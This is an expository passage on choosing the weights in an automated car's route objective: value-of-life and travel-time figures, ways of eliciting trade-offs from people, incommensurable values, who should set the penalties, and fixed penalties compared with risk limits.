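The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes how researchers estimate the value of preventing a death. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used the victim's lost earnings, which leaves out most of the reasons people care about staying alive. Researchers now study how people choose between money and safety, either by looking at purchases such as bicycle helmets and safer cars or by asking people in surveys what they would pay to avoid a risk. Surveys let researchers describe the risk exactly, but the amounts people give often don't rise in proportion to it.

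The most widely cited studies compare wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,420 more and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, workers who take it accept the extra risk at a rate of $14.2 million per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers have to separate the effect of risk on pay from other influences. They also have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

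The department's figure comes entirely from wage studies. In 2013 it considered 15 that used a complete national count of deaths at work. It excluded six and averaged the other nine, which gave $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Two of the excluded studies had produced values of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which the department considered implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million.

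Since then the department has updated the figure with a formula:

new value = old value × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which the value rises when real incomes rise by 1%. Published estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 1.6, and the department chose 1. The rise from $9.1 million to $14.2 million therefore reflects inflation and higher incomes, not new evidence about how people weigh risk. The nine studies' results are in 1997 to 2003 dollars, so the current figure still depends on what workers accepted around that time.

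The department also tells its analysts to repeat their calculations with a high and a low value. When the main figure was $9.6 million, these were $13.4 million and $5.4 million. The same proportions today would give a range of about $8 million to $20 million.

### The value of an injury

Wage studies cannot supply a value for every kind of injury, so the department uses researchers' ratings of how much healthy life each injury takes away, counting both severity and duration. The researchers grouped the injuries into classes, and each class is valued at a fraction of a statistical life, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one. An injured person counts once, in the class of their worst injury. These fractions are still in use, and FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work and legal costs to the resulting values.

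A serious injury has a fraction of 0.105, and 0.105 times $14.2 million is $1.49 million, almost exactly the $1.5 million that the designer in the running example charged for an injury. But the designer's forecast of one injury per million trips did not specify how bad the injuries were. If it counts every injury in a police report, most will be much less severe. For an injury of unknown severity, the 2024 guidance gives only $229,800 in 2023 dollars.

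The car changes route at $1 million, which lies between the two figures. A designer who charges $1.5 million gets plan A and one who charges $229,800 gets plan B, even if they agree about how bad each kind of injury is. The price has to refer to the same events that the forecast counts. Matching the two is easier than getting the value of a life right, and in this example it makes more difference to the result.

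### The value of an hour

Travellers value shorter trips because they could spend the time saved working or enjoying themselves, and because travelling can be unpleasant. Researchers estimate the value of travel time from surveys and from choices such as paying a toll to avoid a slower free road. *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (White, 2016) sets the value of personal time on local trips at half of median household income per hour. Median household income in 2015 was $56,516, or $27.20 for each of 2,080 working hours, so an hour of travel was worth $13.60. The same calculation with newer data gives $21.80 per person-hour in 2024 dollars, the value in use in 2026. Business travel has a higher value, $37.20, because the employer is paying for the time.

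White considers 35% to 60% of hourly income plausible for personal local travel, which would now be about $15 to $26 an hour, a range that includes the illustrative $24. The value may be lower for a self-driving taxi because the passenger can do something else. White notes that faster travel adds little to how much people produce if they can work on the way, and that some studies find lower values for passengers than for drivers. Time spent waiting for the taxi counts double.

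The value of time is per person, so the value of a minute depends on how many people are in the car. With one passenger at $24 an hour, plan B's three minutes are worth $1.20, which is less than the $1.30 of extra wear and injury risk. With two passengers they are worth $2.40, so the car should choose plan B, even if the second passenger doubles the expected number of injuries.

### How much risk a minute is worth

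These prices give the exchange rate between lateness and harm:

risk worth taking to save one minute = price of a minute ÷ price of the harm

At $24 an hour, a minute of a passenger's time is worth $0.40. Dividing that by $14.2 million, the value of a statistical life, gives an equivalent death risk of about 1 in 35 million. If 35.5 million passengers each arrive a minute sooner and one extra person dies, the gain and the loss cancel out in the objective. One statistical life is worth about 590,000 hours, or 67 years counting day and night.

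Both figures should be in the same year's dollars. The official values for 2024, $21.80 for an hour and $13.7 million for a statistical life, give a similar result. At these values, a minute is worth the same as a 1 in 37.7 million risk of death, and a statistical life is worth about 628,000 hours. The table extends the calculation to injuries.

| Harm | Fraction of a statistical life | Value at $14.2 million | Risk worth one minute at $24 an hour | Risk worth one minute at official 2024 values |
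|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 0.003 | $42,600 | 1 in 107,000 | 1 in 113,000 |
| Moderate injury | 0.047 | $667,400 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Serious injury | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 4.0 million |
| Severe injury | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 1 in 9.4 million | 1 in 10.0 million |
| Critical injury | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1 in 21.1 million | 1 in 22.4 million |
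| Death | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 in 35.5 million | 1 in 37.7 million |

At these rates, saving three minutes justifies about 0.8 extra serious injuries per million trips. Plan B adds only 0.2, so it is the better plan on time and injuries alone. Plan A is better overall in the running example only because plan B also causes an extra dollar of wear.

The two columns of risks agree closely because they use similar inputs, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is accurate. At the extremes of the plausible ranges for the value of time and the value of life, a statistical life could be worth from about 295,000 to 1.25 million hours. A designer who can only narrow the rate to within a factor of four still has a far better estimate than the one used for the simulated car described earlier, which equated a collision with 200 seconds of delay.

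### When states raised the speed limit

The official rates come from choices that people make about their own jobs and journeys. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) instead studies a choice that governments made for everyone on the road. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways, but not urban ones, from 55 to 65 miles an hour. In states that raised it, journeys took less time and more people died.

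Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that the new limit raised actual speeds by about 3.5%, or 2 miles an hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the 2004 journal version of *Using Mandated Speed Limits*, the increase in speed is 4%, or 2.5 miles an hour. Across the 21 adopting states with complete data, travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

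This is the most that the adopting states could have valued a statistical life, assuming they understood the trade. A state that valued preventing a death at $2 million would have kept the old limit, because the new one meant giving up $2 million to gain $1.54 million of time. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the value itself, using differences between states in how likely they were to adopt the new limit. Most of those estimates were below $1.54 million, but they were very imprecise.

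At the implied rate of 125,000 hours per death, a minute is worth a death risk of 1 in 7.5 million, five times the risk that the official values allow. Three of the nine wage studies behind the department's figure also report their results in 1997 dollars. Those results range from $4.7 million to $5.3 million, at least three times the limit from the highways. A designer who used the highway rate would price a serious injury at about $315,000, and the car would take plan B.

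There are good reasons not to do that. The sampling error alone is about a third of the $1.54 million. The result would also drop to $0.77 million if an hour were valued at half the average wage. Deaths on other roads may have fallen if the new limit drew traffic away from more dangerous roads or let police work elsewhere, and counting only rural highways would then overstate the deaths the limit caused.

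The inference also assumes that state officials foresaw the deaths. If they expected the fatality rate to rise by 7% and it rose by 35%, they would have believed they were gaining about 625,000 hours for each death, which is almost exactly the official rate. Their decision could therefore reflect either a low value of life or an ordinary value and a bad forecast. Workers can misjudge risks too, but the wage studies draw on many people who each had their own safety at stake. This makes the studies a better source for a designer, and if their estimates are too high, the car will only be somewhat slow.

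### Where the rates fail on a single trip

Official values are averages meant for judging projects that affect thousands of journeys. A car has to choose a route for one passenger on one day, and the average can be badly wrong for that trip.

Lateness is the clearest case. White assumes that every minute saved has the same value, because a road project combines many small savings and nobody can tell which of them matter. A passenger going to the airport with an hour to spare might not pay anything to save three minutes, but for one with little time left, those minutes may decide whether they catch the flight. Suppose missing it costs $300, and the chance of missing it is 2% under plan A and 1% under plan B. Plan B then avoids $3 of expected loss that the price per minute does not include, which is far more than the ten cents by which plan A won.

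The designer can fix this by adding the chance of missing a deadline to the list, as long as the passenger tells the car the deadline and how much it matters. This chance is harder to measure than travel time because it depends on the whole range of each plan's possible durations, whereas a price per minute can be applied to the average. The US Department of Transportation has no standard value for reliability, partly for this reason.

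Averages and totals also don't show who bears the risk. Plan B's extra injuries cost 30 cents a trip whether they happen to the passenger, who gains three minutes, or to cyclists, who gain nothing. The department accepts that a road project with large net benefits can leave some people worse off. It encourages applicants to report who gains and who loses, but doesn't recommend how to weight the different groups. It uses one value of life for the whole country, regardless of age or income, which at least prevents an analyst from valuing a death in a poor district less than one in a rich district.

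If a taxi company valued each minute at what the passenger earns instead of using an average, saving a minute for someone who earns $200 an hour would justify a death risk of 1 in 4.3 million instead of 1 in 35.5 million. Pedestrians would bear part of that risk, so rich passengers would in effect be paying to endanger other people. Using one value of time for everyone avoids this. A designer can also list harm to passengers and harm to others as separate attributes, and give a larger penalty to harm to people who never agreed to the trip.

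Finally, prices for small risks cannot simply be scaled up to large ones. The department assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, but warns that this fails once the payment is a substantial part of a person's income. At a constant rate, someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, which few people could afford. Many would also refuse $1.42 million to accept that risk.

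An objective with a fixed price per death ignores this difference. Suppose a car's brakes fail, and it can either hit a pedestrian, who will almost certainly die, or swerve into an unoccupied electrical substation and do $20 million of damage. At $14.2 million per death, it hits the pedestrian. The workers in the wage studies agreed only to slightly more danger for slightly more pay. Their choices are reasonable evidence for pricing risks of a few in a million, as in plans A and B, but a designer needs another rule for the rare case in which the car predicts that a particular person will probably die.

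## Asking people for weights, and what to do when they refuse or disagree

Governments publish no price for a ride that frightens the passenger, and the official value of an hour is a poor guide to what an hour is worth to one person on a given morning. Without a suitable official figure, a designer has to ask people how much of one thing they would give up for another. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, the decision analyst Keeney (2002) calls these exchange rates value trade-offs and identifies 12 mistakes that people frequently make when they try to state one.

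### Three ways to ask

The *standard gamble* offers a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. Suppose the passenger owns the car and can either arrive ten minutes late for certain or take a rough short cut that always gets them there on time. On the short cut, the car is unharmed with probability p and otherwise has $400 of damage. The designer varies p until the passenger has no preference, and that value of p is the indifference point. If it is 0.99, being ten minutes late is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $400. Avoiding the delay is therefore worth $4, or 40 cents a minute.

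This works less well for rare harms. If an injury is priced at $1.5 million, ten minutes are worth an injury risk of 1 in 375,000, so the indifference point is 0.9999973. A passenger who said 0.99999 would be pricing an injury at $400,000, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those two probabilities.

*Swing weighting* gets weights from people without using gambles. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes the steps. The designer asks people to imagine an option with the worst level of each attribute found among the available options. For the three plans across town, that is a trip with 30 minutes of travel, 1.2 injuries per million trips and $40 of wear. People then say which attribute they would most like to move from its worst level to its best, and that swing gets a weight of 100. They rate the other swings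 against it.

Someone who agreed with the designer's prices would choose wear first, because that swing is worth $38. Cutting the trip from 30 minutes to 25 is worth $2, so it gets a weight of 5.3. Cutting injuries from 1.2 per million to 1.0 is worth 30 cents and gets 0.8. Dividing each weight by the size of its swing recovers the original prices, about 40 cents a minute and $1.5 million an injury. Safety gets a low weight because the three plans are almost equally safe, not because this person cares little about injuries.

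The designer can also infer prices from choices between pairs of outcomes. A passenger who would pay a $1 toll to save four minutes, but not to save two, values a minute at somewhere between 25 and 50 cents. With many people, or with one person whose answers vary, designers commonly use a statistical model such as

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

and have a computer find the prices that make the recorded choices most probable. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance. So if half the passengers would pay $1.20 to save three minutes, the fitted price is about 40 cents a minute.

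### "Ten times as important"

It would be simpler to ask people how much each attribute matters, but an answer such as "safety matters ten times as much as speed" has no units, unlike an exchange rate. It has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how much safety and how much speed. In the table, it means "this change in injury risk matters ten times as much as this change in travel time", with time valued at 40 cents a minute.

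| Change in travel time | Change in injury risk | Implied price of an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2 in a million | $100 million |
| 60 minutes | 10 in a million | $24 million |
| 60 minutes | From no risk to certain injury | $240 |

If damage is penalised in full, the car takes plan A under the first two readings and plan B under the third. Nothing in the sentence favours one reading over another.

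Weights on scales that run from the worst available option to the best therefore have to change whenever those options change. If the gap in travel time doubles, the weight on travel time should double relative to the others. Researchers have tested whether people make this adjustment, using an index that runs from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 and swing weighting scored 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute would make up for a given change in another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

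Other experiments found similar failures. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tried, and Monat gives their average as 0.34. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, then changed the alternatives, but the weights barely moved. They thought the students already had plausible ranges in mind and saw no reason to abandon them. Relying on such ranges is a sensible way to answer a vague question, but the designer can't see which ranges each person has in mind.

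Monat gives an example in which this leads to a bad purchase. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car gets 7 points and the most expensive gets 3, although the most expensive is better in every other respect and costs only $200 more. If the buyer adjusted fully for the narrow range of prices, the weight on price would fall to 0.18 and the result would reverse. But if the buyer adjusted at an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the weight on price would be 0.51 and the cheapest car would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94.

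Monat concludes that analysts should let people keep their fixed sense of importance and score each option against the best and worst values they can imagine, rather than the best and worst on offer. In a trial with 42 students and staff, this method ranked the middle car above the cheapest for every participant. The cheapest car was $100 less but no better in any other respect. Swing weighting ranked it above the middle car for 14% of participants. However, Monat designed the trial around near-equal prices, where swing weighting is weakest, and judged the results by what a reasonable buyer would want. Monat's method also makes the meaning of a weight depend on the range each person imagines. The participants' idea of a terrible price ran from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people who give price the same weight can be trading money against other features at very different rates.

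For a car, it is safer to ask people how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a given amount of extra risk. Trade-off questions like this came closest to the correct adjustment in Fischer's experiments. But they were biased too, because people gave more weight to the most important attribute than they did under the other two methods. The penalty for an injury will therefore depend partly on how the designer asks the question.

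### People who refuse to name a price

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied people's reactions to *taboo trade-offs*, which set money against something a community treats as beyond price. They recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 as clearly libertarian, conservative, liberal or socialist. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine contested ones, including human organs, votes and adoption rights for orphans. On a seven-point index of outrage, the routine purchases averaged 2.68 and the contested ones 4.48, though libertarians hardly objected to either.

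The second experiment is closer to a designer's position. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver to give to one of two dying boys. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether the decision was quick and easy or slow and difficult.

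When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and spending $1 million on the hospital's other needs, people were least outraged if he saved Johnny quickly (1.51). Outrage was 3.43 if he saved Johnny after long thought, and 5.71 if he chose the hospital's other needs after long thought. When he had to choose between two boys, deliberation reduced outrage, which averaged 3.18 for a slow decision and 4.37 for a quick one.

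A designer who carefully works out the price of an injured child is doing what these participants condemned. Their ratings suggest that asking people directly about money will get angry answers from some and no answer from others, though the participants were judging a stranger in a story and might accept such trades in their own lives. *What's bad is easy* warns that asking people to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars can exclude people who would otherwise want a say. Gregory, who writes about environmental risk, blames the disappointing record of many community risk policies partly on reluctance to face trade-offs at all.

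Rewording the question can help when people refuse to give a weight. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two priceless things. A designer could avoid mentioning money and ask how many broken wrists are as bad as one broken back. But if rewording the same trade-off changes the answer, the designer has reason to doubt that either answer measures a settled exchange rate.

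Refusal can also be principled. Tetlock and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability, which holds that some relationships partly consist in not making certain comparisons. On this view, someone who would put a price on a friendship doesn't fully understand what friendship is. A parent may refuse to price a child's safety for this reason and still drive the child to a swimming lesson every week, despite the small risk. The refusal expresses what being a parent involves, and recording it as a demand for zero risk or an infinite price would be a mistake.

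### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers hold that certain pairs of options have no correct exchange rate, and call such options *incommensurable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the weaker sense, people can rank two options, but there is no fact about how much better one is. For example, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast, but not by any particular amount. In the stronger sense, which is Raz's, even a ranking is impossible. The weaker kind is already awkward for a designer. A ranking is enough to choose between two certain outcomes, but weighing a small chance of injury against a certain delay requires knowing how much worse the injury is.

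The main evidence for the stronger kind is the *small-improvement argument*. In Raz's example, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or a clarinettist.

1. Neither career seems better than the other.
2. Suppose, then, that they are equally good.
3. A slightly better legal career, with a little more pay, would be better than the original legal career.
4. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so the improved legal career would be better than the musical one.
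5. But it doesn't seem better. The person is as undecided as before.
6. So the two original careers weren't equally good. Neither was better, neither was worse and they were not equal.

If the argument is sound, it is a problem for every objective that gives each outcome one number. If the two careers score the same, any improvement to one makes it score higher, and if they score differently, one was already better. So no choice of weights can reproduce the person's judgement.

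Raz concludes that the careers cannot be compared, but the philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, *parity*, in which two options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. To argue that the careers are comparable, she starts with a legal career so dismal that it is obviously worse than the musical one, and therefore comparable with it. She then improves it slightly, in one respect at a time, until it becomes the successful one. If no single small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the successful legal career is also comparable with the musical one.

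Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar steps would "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. *Parity and Comparability* adds that the premise about small steps may assume what Chang needs to prove. Boot sides with Raz and argues that parity would still leave a person with the same difficulty in justifying a choice. That last point matters most to someone who has to write an objective, because neither view provides a number.

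A more ordinary explanation is that people don't know their own values precisely. Suppose a passenger can judge the difference between two routes only to within $3. Shortening one route by a minute changes its value by 40 cents, which is too little to notice, so the passenger stays undecided although an exact ranking exists. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) replies that some hard choices would remain even for somebody who knew everything relevant. In the draft's simplest case, a person tastes two teas and is the final authority on which tastes better at that moment. The person can find neither tastier, and may still find neither tastier after one is slightly improved.

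The tea example is less decisive than it looks, because people may be the best judges of their own tastes and still be unable to detect very small differences in them. Chang also argues that hard cases are not merely vague, because people may resolve a vague case by stipulating a meaning or tossing a coin, and nobody should place a foster child that way. But a coin toss could be wrong because of what a court owes the child, however the two homes compare, and Chang accepts that such outside duties exist. The small-improvement argument therefore describes a real pattern in people's judgements but does not establish its cause.

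### A machine that reports a hard choice

According to Chang's draft, current AI design assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or as good as another. A machine built this way has three acceptable outputs: choose the first, choose the second, or toss a coin. Chang proposes adding a fourth, in which the machine reports that the choice is hard and passes it to people.

In the draft's hiring example, Arun is highly productive, Bing is creative and works well with others, and the machine reports that they are on a par. If the hiring committee commits itself to productivity, the machine changes the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead and preserves its earlier rankings. If the committee picks Arun without making that commitment, the machine records the pick and leaves the weights alone. Chang insists that the commitment must actually happen and that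 even a perfect prediction of it would not be enough, because on this view the commitment itself gives the option some of its value.

In the draft, Chang also criticises the usual practice of adjusting weights until the output looks right, which is how the eight driving teams described earlier chose theirs. Chang argues that this is backwards because general weights should follow from comparisons of particular options, and that weights giving attractive results in a few cases may give bad ones elsewhere.

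One version of the proposal replaces each weight with an interval. The car could price a minute at anywhere from 30 to 60 cents and act only when every value in that range favours the same plan. Plan B saves three minutes compared with plan A, worth between $0.90 and $1.80, but costs $1.30 more in wear and injury risk. The better plan depends on which value is used, so the car asks the passenger. Cutting plan B's wear by 10 cents lowers the extra cost to $1.20, but the better plan still depends on the value, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Plan C saves two minutes compared with plan B, worth at most $1.20, but does $37 more damage, so the car rejects it without asking anyone.

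So the intervals keep the clear verdict and lose only the one that depended on ten cents. They don't require parity to exist, since a designer who believes in one exact but unknown price would also have the car ask the passenger when the answer depends on that price. The two designers would disagree about whether the passenger's reply reveals a value or helps to create it, but both cars would ask about plans A and B.

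The ends of the interval are still exact numbers that somebody has to choose. Asking also takes time. A taxi has time to ask about its route before it sets off, but not to ask whether to brake for something that may be a child. Chang accepts that the approach may be too slow for some uses and sees this as a reason to keep AI from deciding alone where hard cases are common.

### Does every choice reveal a rate?

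Economists usually reply to people who refuse to trade that their choices may contradict what they say about infinite value, a point Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A passenger crossing town has to take some route. Choosing plan B implies that saving three minutes was worth $1.30 of wear and risk, and choosing plan A implies that it was not, so refusing to state a rate would only hide the one the passenger is using.

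This is right about a car with a fixed weighted sum, whatever its makers say about not pricing lives. The claim about people is weaker, because a single choice gives only a bound. A passenger who prefers plan A to plan B reveals that

3 × price of a minute < $1 + 0.2 × price of an injury in millions of dollars

The running example satisfies this with 40 cents a minute and $1.5 million an injury. So would a passenger who valued a minute at $1 and an injury at $11 million, or one who valued a minute at 5 cents and didn't care about injuries. Further choices between different routes would narrow the possibilities, provided that the passenger applied the same prices each time and nothing else, such as a nicer view, affected the choice.

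People often don't give the same harm the same weight. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, gave each of 380 people one of two versions of a choice about farmland. In the first, one plan would feed 100 families without harming the rainforest, and the other would feed 500 and destroy an acre. In the second, the plans would feed the same numbers of families but destroy one acre and two acres respectively. In both versions, destroying one more acre would feed 400 more families. Only 46.1% accepted that trade when they could avoid all harm, compared with 78.4% when they couldn't.

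The pattern held for real donations. Registered Democrats and Republicans chose what to give to campaign groups, knowing that a raffle would decide whose choice was carried out. They could give an extra $2 to their own side only by also giving an extra $1 to the other. When declining meant giving the other side nothing, 35.1% accepted, compared with 67.5% when the other side would get at least $2 either way.

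No constant penalty rate fits both versions, but a more complicated objective could if it added a fixed penalty for doing any harm at all. The first acre harmed would then add more to the penalty than the second. This is close to Berman and Kupor's explanation that people have a separate wish to avoid harming altogether. Their results therefore count against a constant rate without ruling out every consistent objective. They also matter for how a designer words the question. Comparing plan B with a perfectly safe trip invites the stricter answer, but every real trip carries some risk, so comparing two risky trips matches the choice the car will face.

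Other answers fit no stable price. Suppose a passenger pays $1 to save three minutes on Monday and, on an identical trip on Tuesday, refuses to pay $1 to save four. Monday's choice implies that a minute is worth more than 33 cents to the passenger, while Tuesday's implies less than 25. The statistical model will still produce a price, because it treats departures from its prediction as chance, but that price summarises the two days and may not be a rate the passenger held on either. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* notes that the theorems guaranteeing utilities and trade-offs apply to people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, and that real decision makers are not always rational in this sense.

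A person can therefore truthfully say "I have no rate". But the passenger still has to travel, and if the car uses a weighted sum, the sum needs a number. If the passenger doesn't give one, whoever writes the objective has to choose it.

### Whose weights count

Carmakers and regulators have a stake in these rates, as do passengers and pedestrians. The maker wants customers and fears lawsuits, and the regulator answers to all of them. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) ask who should decide a related trade-off between accuracy and speed, meaning how quickly an automated car decides, not how fast it travels. The car's cameras and other sensors can give conflicting readings of what is ahead, and reconciling them takes time. Waiting gives a more accurate picture, but waiting too long can cause a crash.

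The best balance depends on the situation. Cooper and Levy suggest that a car on an empty country road has time to check whether it has seen a distant pedestrian, but that in a busy city, taking half a second to check could be fatal. They object to leaving the balance entirely to engineers, because the choice looks technical but also decides how the public's safety is traded against efficiency. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acts mainly by ordering recalls afterwards. The US drug regulator, by contrast, requires trial data before a medicine goes on sale.

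Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that let regulators see how each car handles the trade-off. Regulators could then set standards before cars go on sale and investigate crashes more reliably. There is a precedent in Facebook, which already monitors its own systems for inconsistent data. The car industry's record is a reason to build such tools. Volkswagen used hidden devices to misreport diesel emissions for years, and a carmaker could likewise blame careless engineering on an unavoidable trade-off.

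Cooper and Levy's main example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The sensors conflicted for more than six seconds while the car failed to settle on a response, and the back-up driver wasn't paying attention. Cooper and Levy think that slowing down would probably have been safe, as there was no other traffic. If it had delayed the car by three seconds, the delay would have cost two cents at 40 cents a minute. At $14.2 million a life, any reduction in the risk of death above 1 in 710 million would have justified that cost. Passengers, pedestrians, makers and regulators could all have agreed on that. The crash is good evidence for inspecting how cars handle uncertainty, but it is little help in deciding what to do when people's rates conflict.

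Inspecting the weights reveals a rate but doesn't establish that it is right, and when people's rates differ, someone must choose how to combine them. Suppose five people price an injury at $0.5 million, $1 million, $1.5 million, $5 million and $20 million, and all agree on 50 cents a minute. The car takes plan B if the price is below $2.5 million, so it takes plan B using the median of $1.5 million but plan A using the mean of $5.6 million. The fifth person could also raise the mean to $41.6 million by exaggerating their answer to $200 million. The median is harder to manipulate, but using it means a majority of passengers can outvote a minority of cyclists who bear much of the danger.

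It helps to separate the decisions by who bears the consequences. Passengers can reasonably decide how to trade off their own time, comfort and money without anyone else's agreement, but they have no such claim over a cyclist's risk. The same limit applies to Chang's proposal. A hiring committee can commit its firm to productivity, but a passenger who commits to arriving early can't do so on behalf of the people crossing the road. A public body has a better claim to set the penalty for harm to others, after hearing from those who bear the risk. The maker's job is then to implement that penalty and let others inspect it.

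Setting prices in public is politically damaging. An agency that spends a year debating how many minutes of other people's time an injured child is worth will anger people by deliberating, as did the hospital director who thought for too long. A maker that leaves the same number undisclosed in its software avoids this anger until somebody finds it.

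## Choosing between a penalty, a limit and a strict ranking

A designer who has a figure for how bad an injury is, from official tables or from asking people, must still choose how to use it in the objective. In most of the examples so far, the objective has subtracted a fixed penalty for every unit of risk. The designer could instead set a limit on risk and have the car go as fast as it can within that limit. Or the designer could rank safety strictly above speed, so that no amount of time saved makes up for any added risk. This choice can change the car's route even when everyone agrees about how much time and safety matter.

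### Compromises that no fixed price selects

Suppose the car has three new plans, and the designer measures each plan's risk by how many units it exceeds the risk of the gentlest route. The penalty is in minutes per unit of risk, so the totals are also in minutes.

| Plan | Minutes | Risk units | Total at a price of 1 | Total at a price of 2 | Total at a price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 0 | 40 | **40** | **40** |
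| Middle | 32 | 6 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| Fast | 20 | 10 | **30** | **40** | 50 |

The car takes the fast plan if the penalty is below 2 minutes per unit of risk, and the slow plan if it is above 2. It never takes the middle plan, because the penalty would have to be both below 1.33 and above 3. The middle plan beats the slow plan only below 1.33, since it saves 8 minutes but adds 6 units of risk. It beats the fast plan only above 3, since the fast plan saves another 12 minutes and adds only 4 more units. A limit of 6 units selects the middle plan, because it rules out the fast plan and the middle plan is quicker than the slow one.

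Whether this is a fault in the fixed penalty depends on what the designer cares about. A car that took the fast plan on 60% of its trips and the slow plan on the rest would average 6 units of risk and 28 minutes, which is four minutes faster than the middle plan at the same average risk. If only the total number of injuries matters, the middle plan is a poor compromise and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. The middle plan makes sense if the risk on each trip matters, for instance because one person's risk-free trip yesterday doesn't justify exposing someone else to 10 units today.

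A designer who thinks this way can still use a penalty, as long as it rises faster than the risk. A penalty of 0.2 minutes times the square of the risk gives totals of 40, 39.2 and 40, so the middle plan has the lowest total. The coefficient has to be between about 0.19 and 0.22, which leaves little room for error. Still, the example shows that the problem is penalising every unit of risk equally, not scoring plans with a single number.

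Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a continuous range of options. A single setting, x, runs from 0 to π/2, or about 1.57. Think of cos(x) as travel time and sin(x) as risk, so that turning x up cuts the time from 1 to 0 and raises the risk from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.6 on risk, the best setting is about 0.64, where the travel time is 0.8. If the designer replaces the limit with a price c, the car minimises

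cos(x) + c × sin(x)

The graph of this sum is an arch for every c, so its lowest point is at one end. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Minimising it therefore gives the maximum risk when c is below 1, and no risk but the longest travel time when c is above 1. The two ends tie when c is exactly 1. When c is 0.75, the designer's preferred setting has a total of 1.25, the highest in the range.

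Mixing the two ends would again do better on average, but in machine learning an average is often useless. Ramirez and colleagues mention models that must fit in a device's memory. A company can't meet that requirement by shipping one model that is too big and another that is smaller than necessary.

### When a fixed price works, and how to find it

Fixed prices do work when each further gain costs more than the last. Ramirez and colleagues prove this for problems in which travel time and risk are both convex, which roughly means that their graphs curve upwards like a bowl. Under some technical conditions, there is then a price at which the plan that a limit would select also has the lowest weighted total. Suppose, for example, that

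minutes = 20 + (10 − risk)² ÷ 5

Like the table above, this curve runs from 40 minutes at no risk to 20 minutes at 10 units. But here the first unit of risk saves 3.8 minutes and the last saves only 0.2. With a penalty of 1.6 minutes per unit, the car chooses 6 units of risk and takes 23.2 minutes. With a penalty of 2 it chooses 5 units, and the designer can get any level in between by adjusting the penalty.

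The designer still has to discover that a limit of 6 units corresponds to a penalty of 1.6 per unit. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment to show how much work this search can take. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted it to use at most half of its connections. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections in use, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five more attempts between those values gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%, and the last was close enough to stop. The search took seven full training runs, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can meet it in one.

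All seven networks in this experiment classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, so even a bad coefficient barely reduced accuracy. Searching for a good coefficient would be slow for a model that takes weeks to train, but quick for a route planner that can recompute a route in a fraction of a second.

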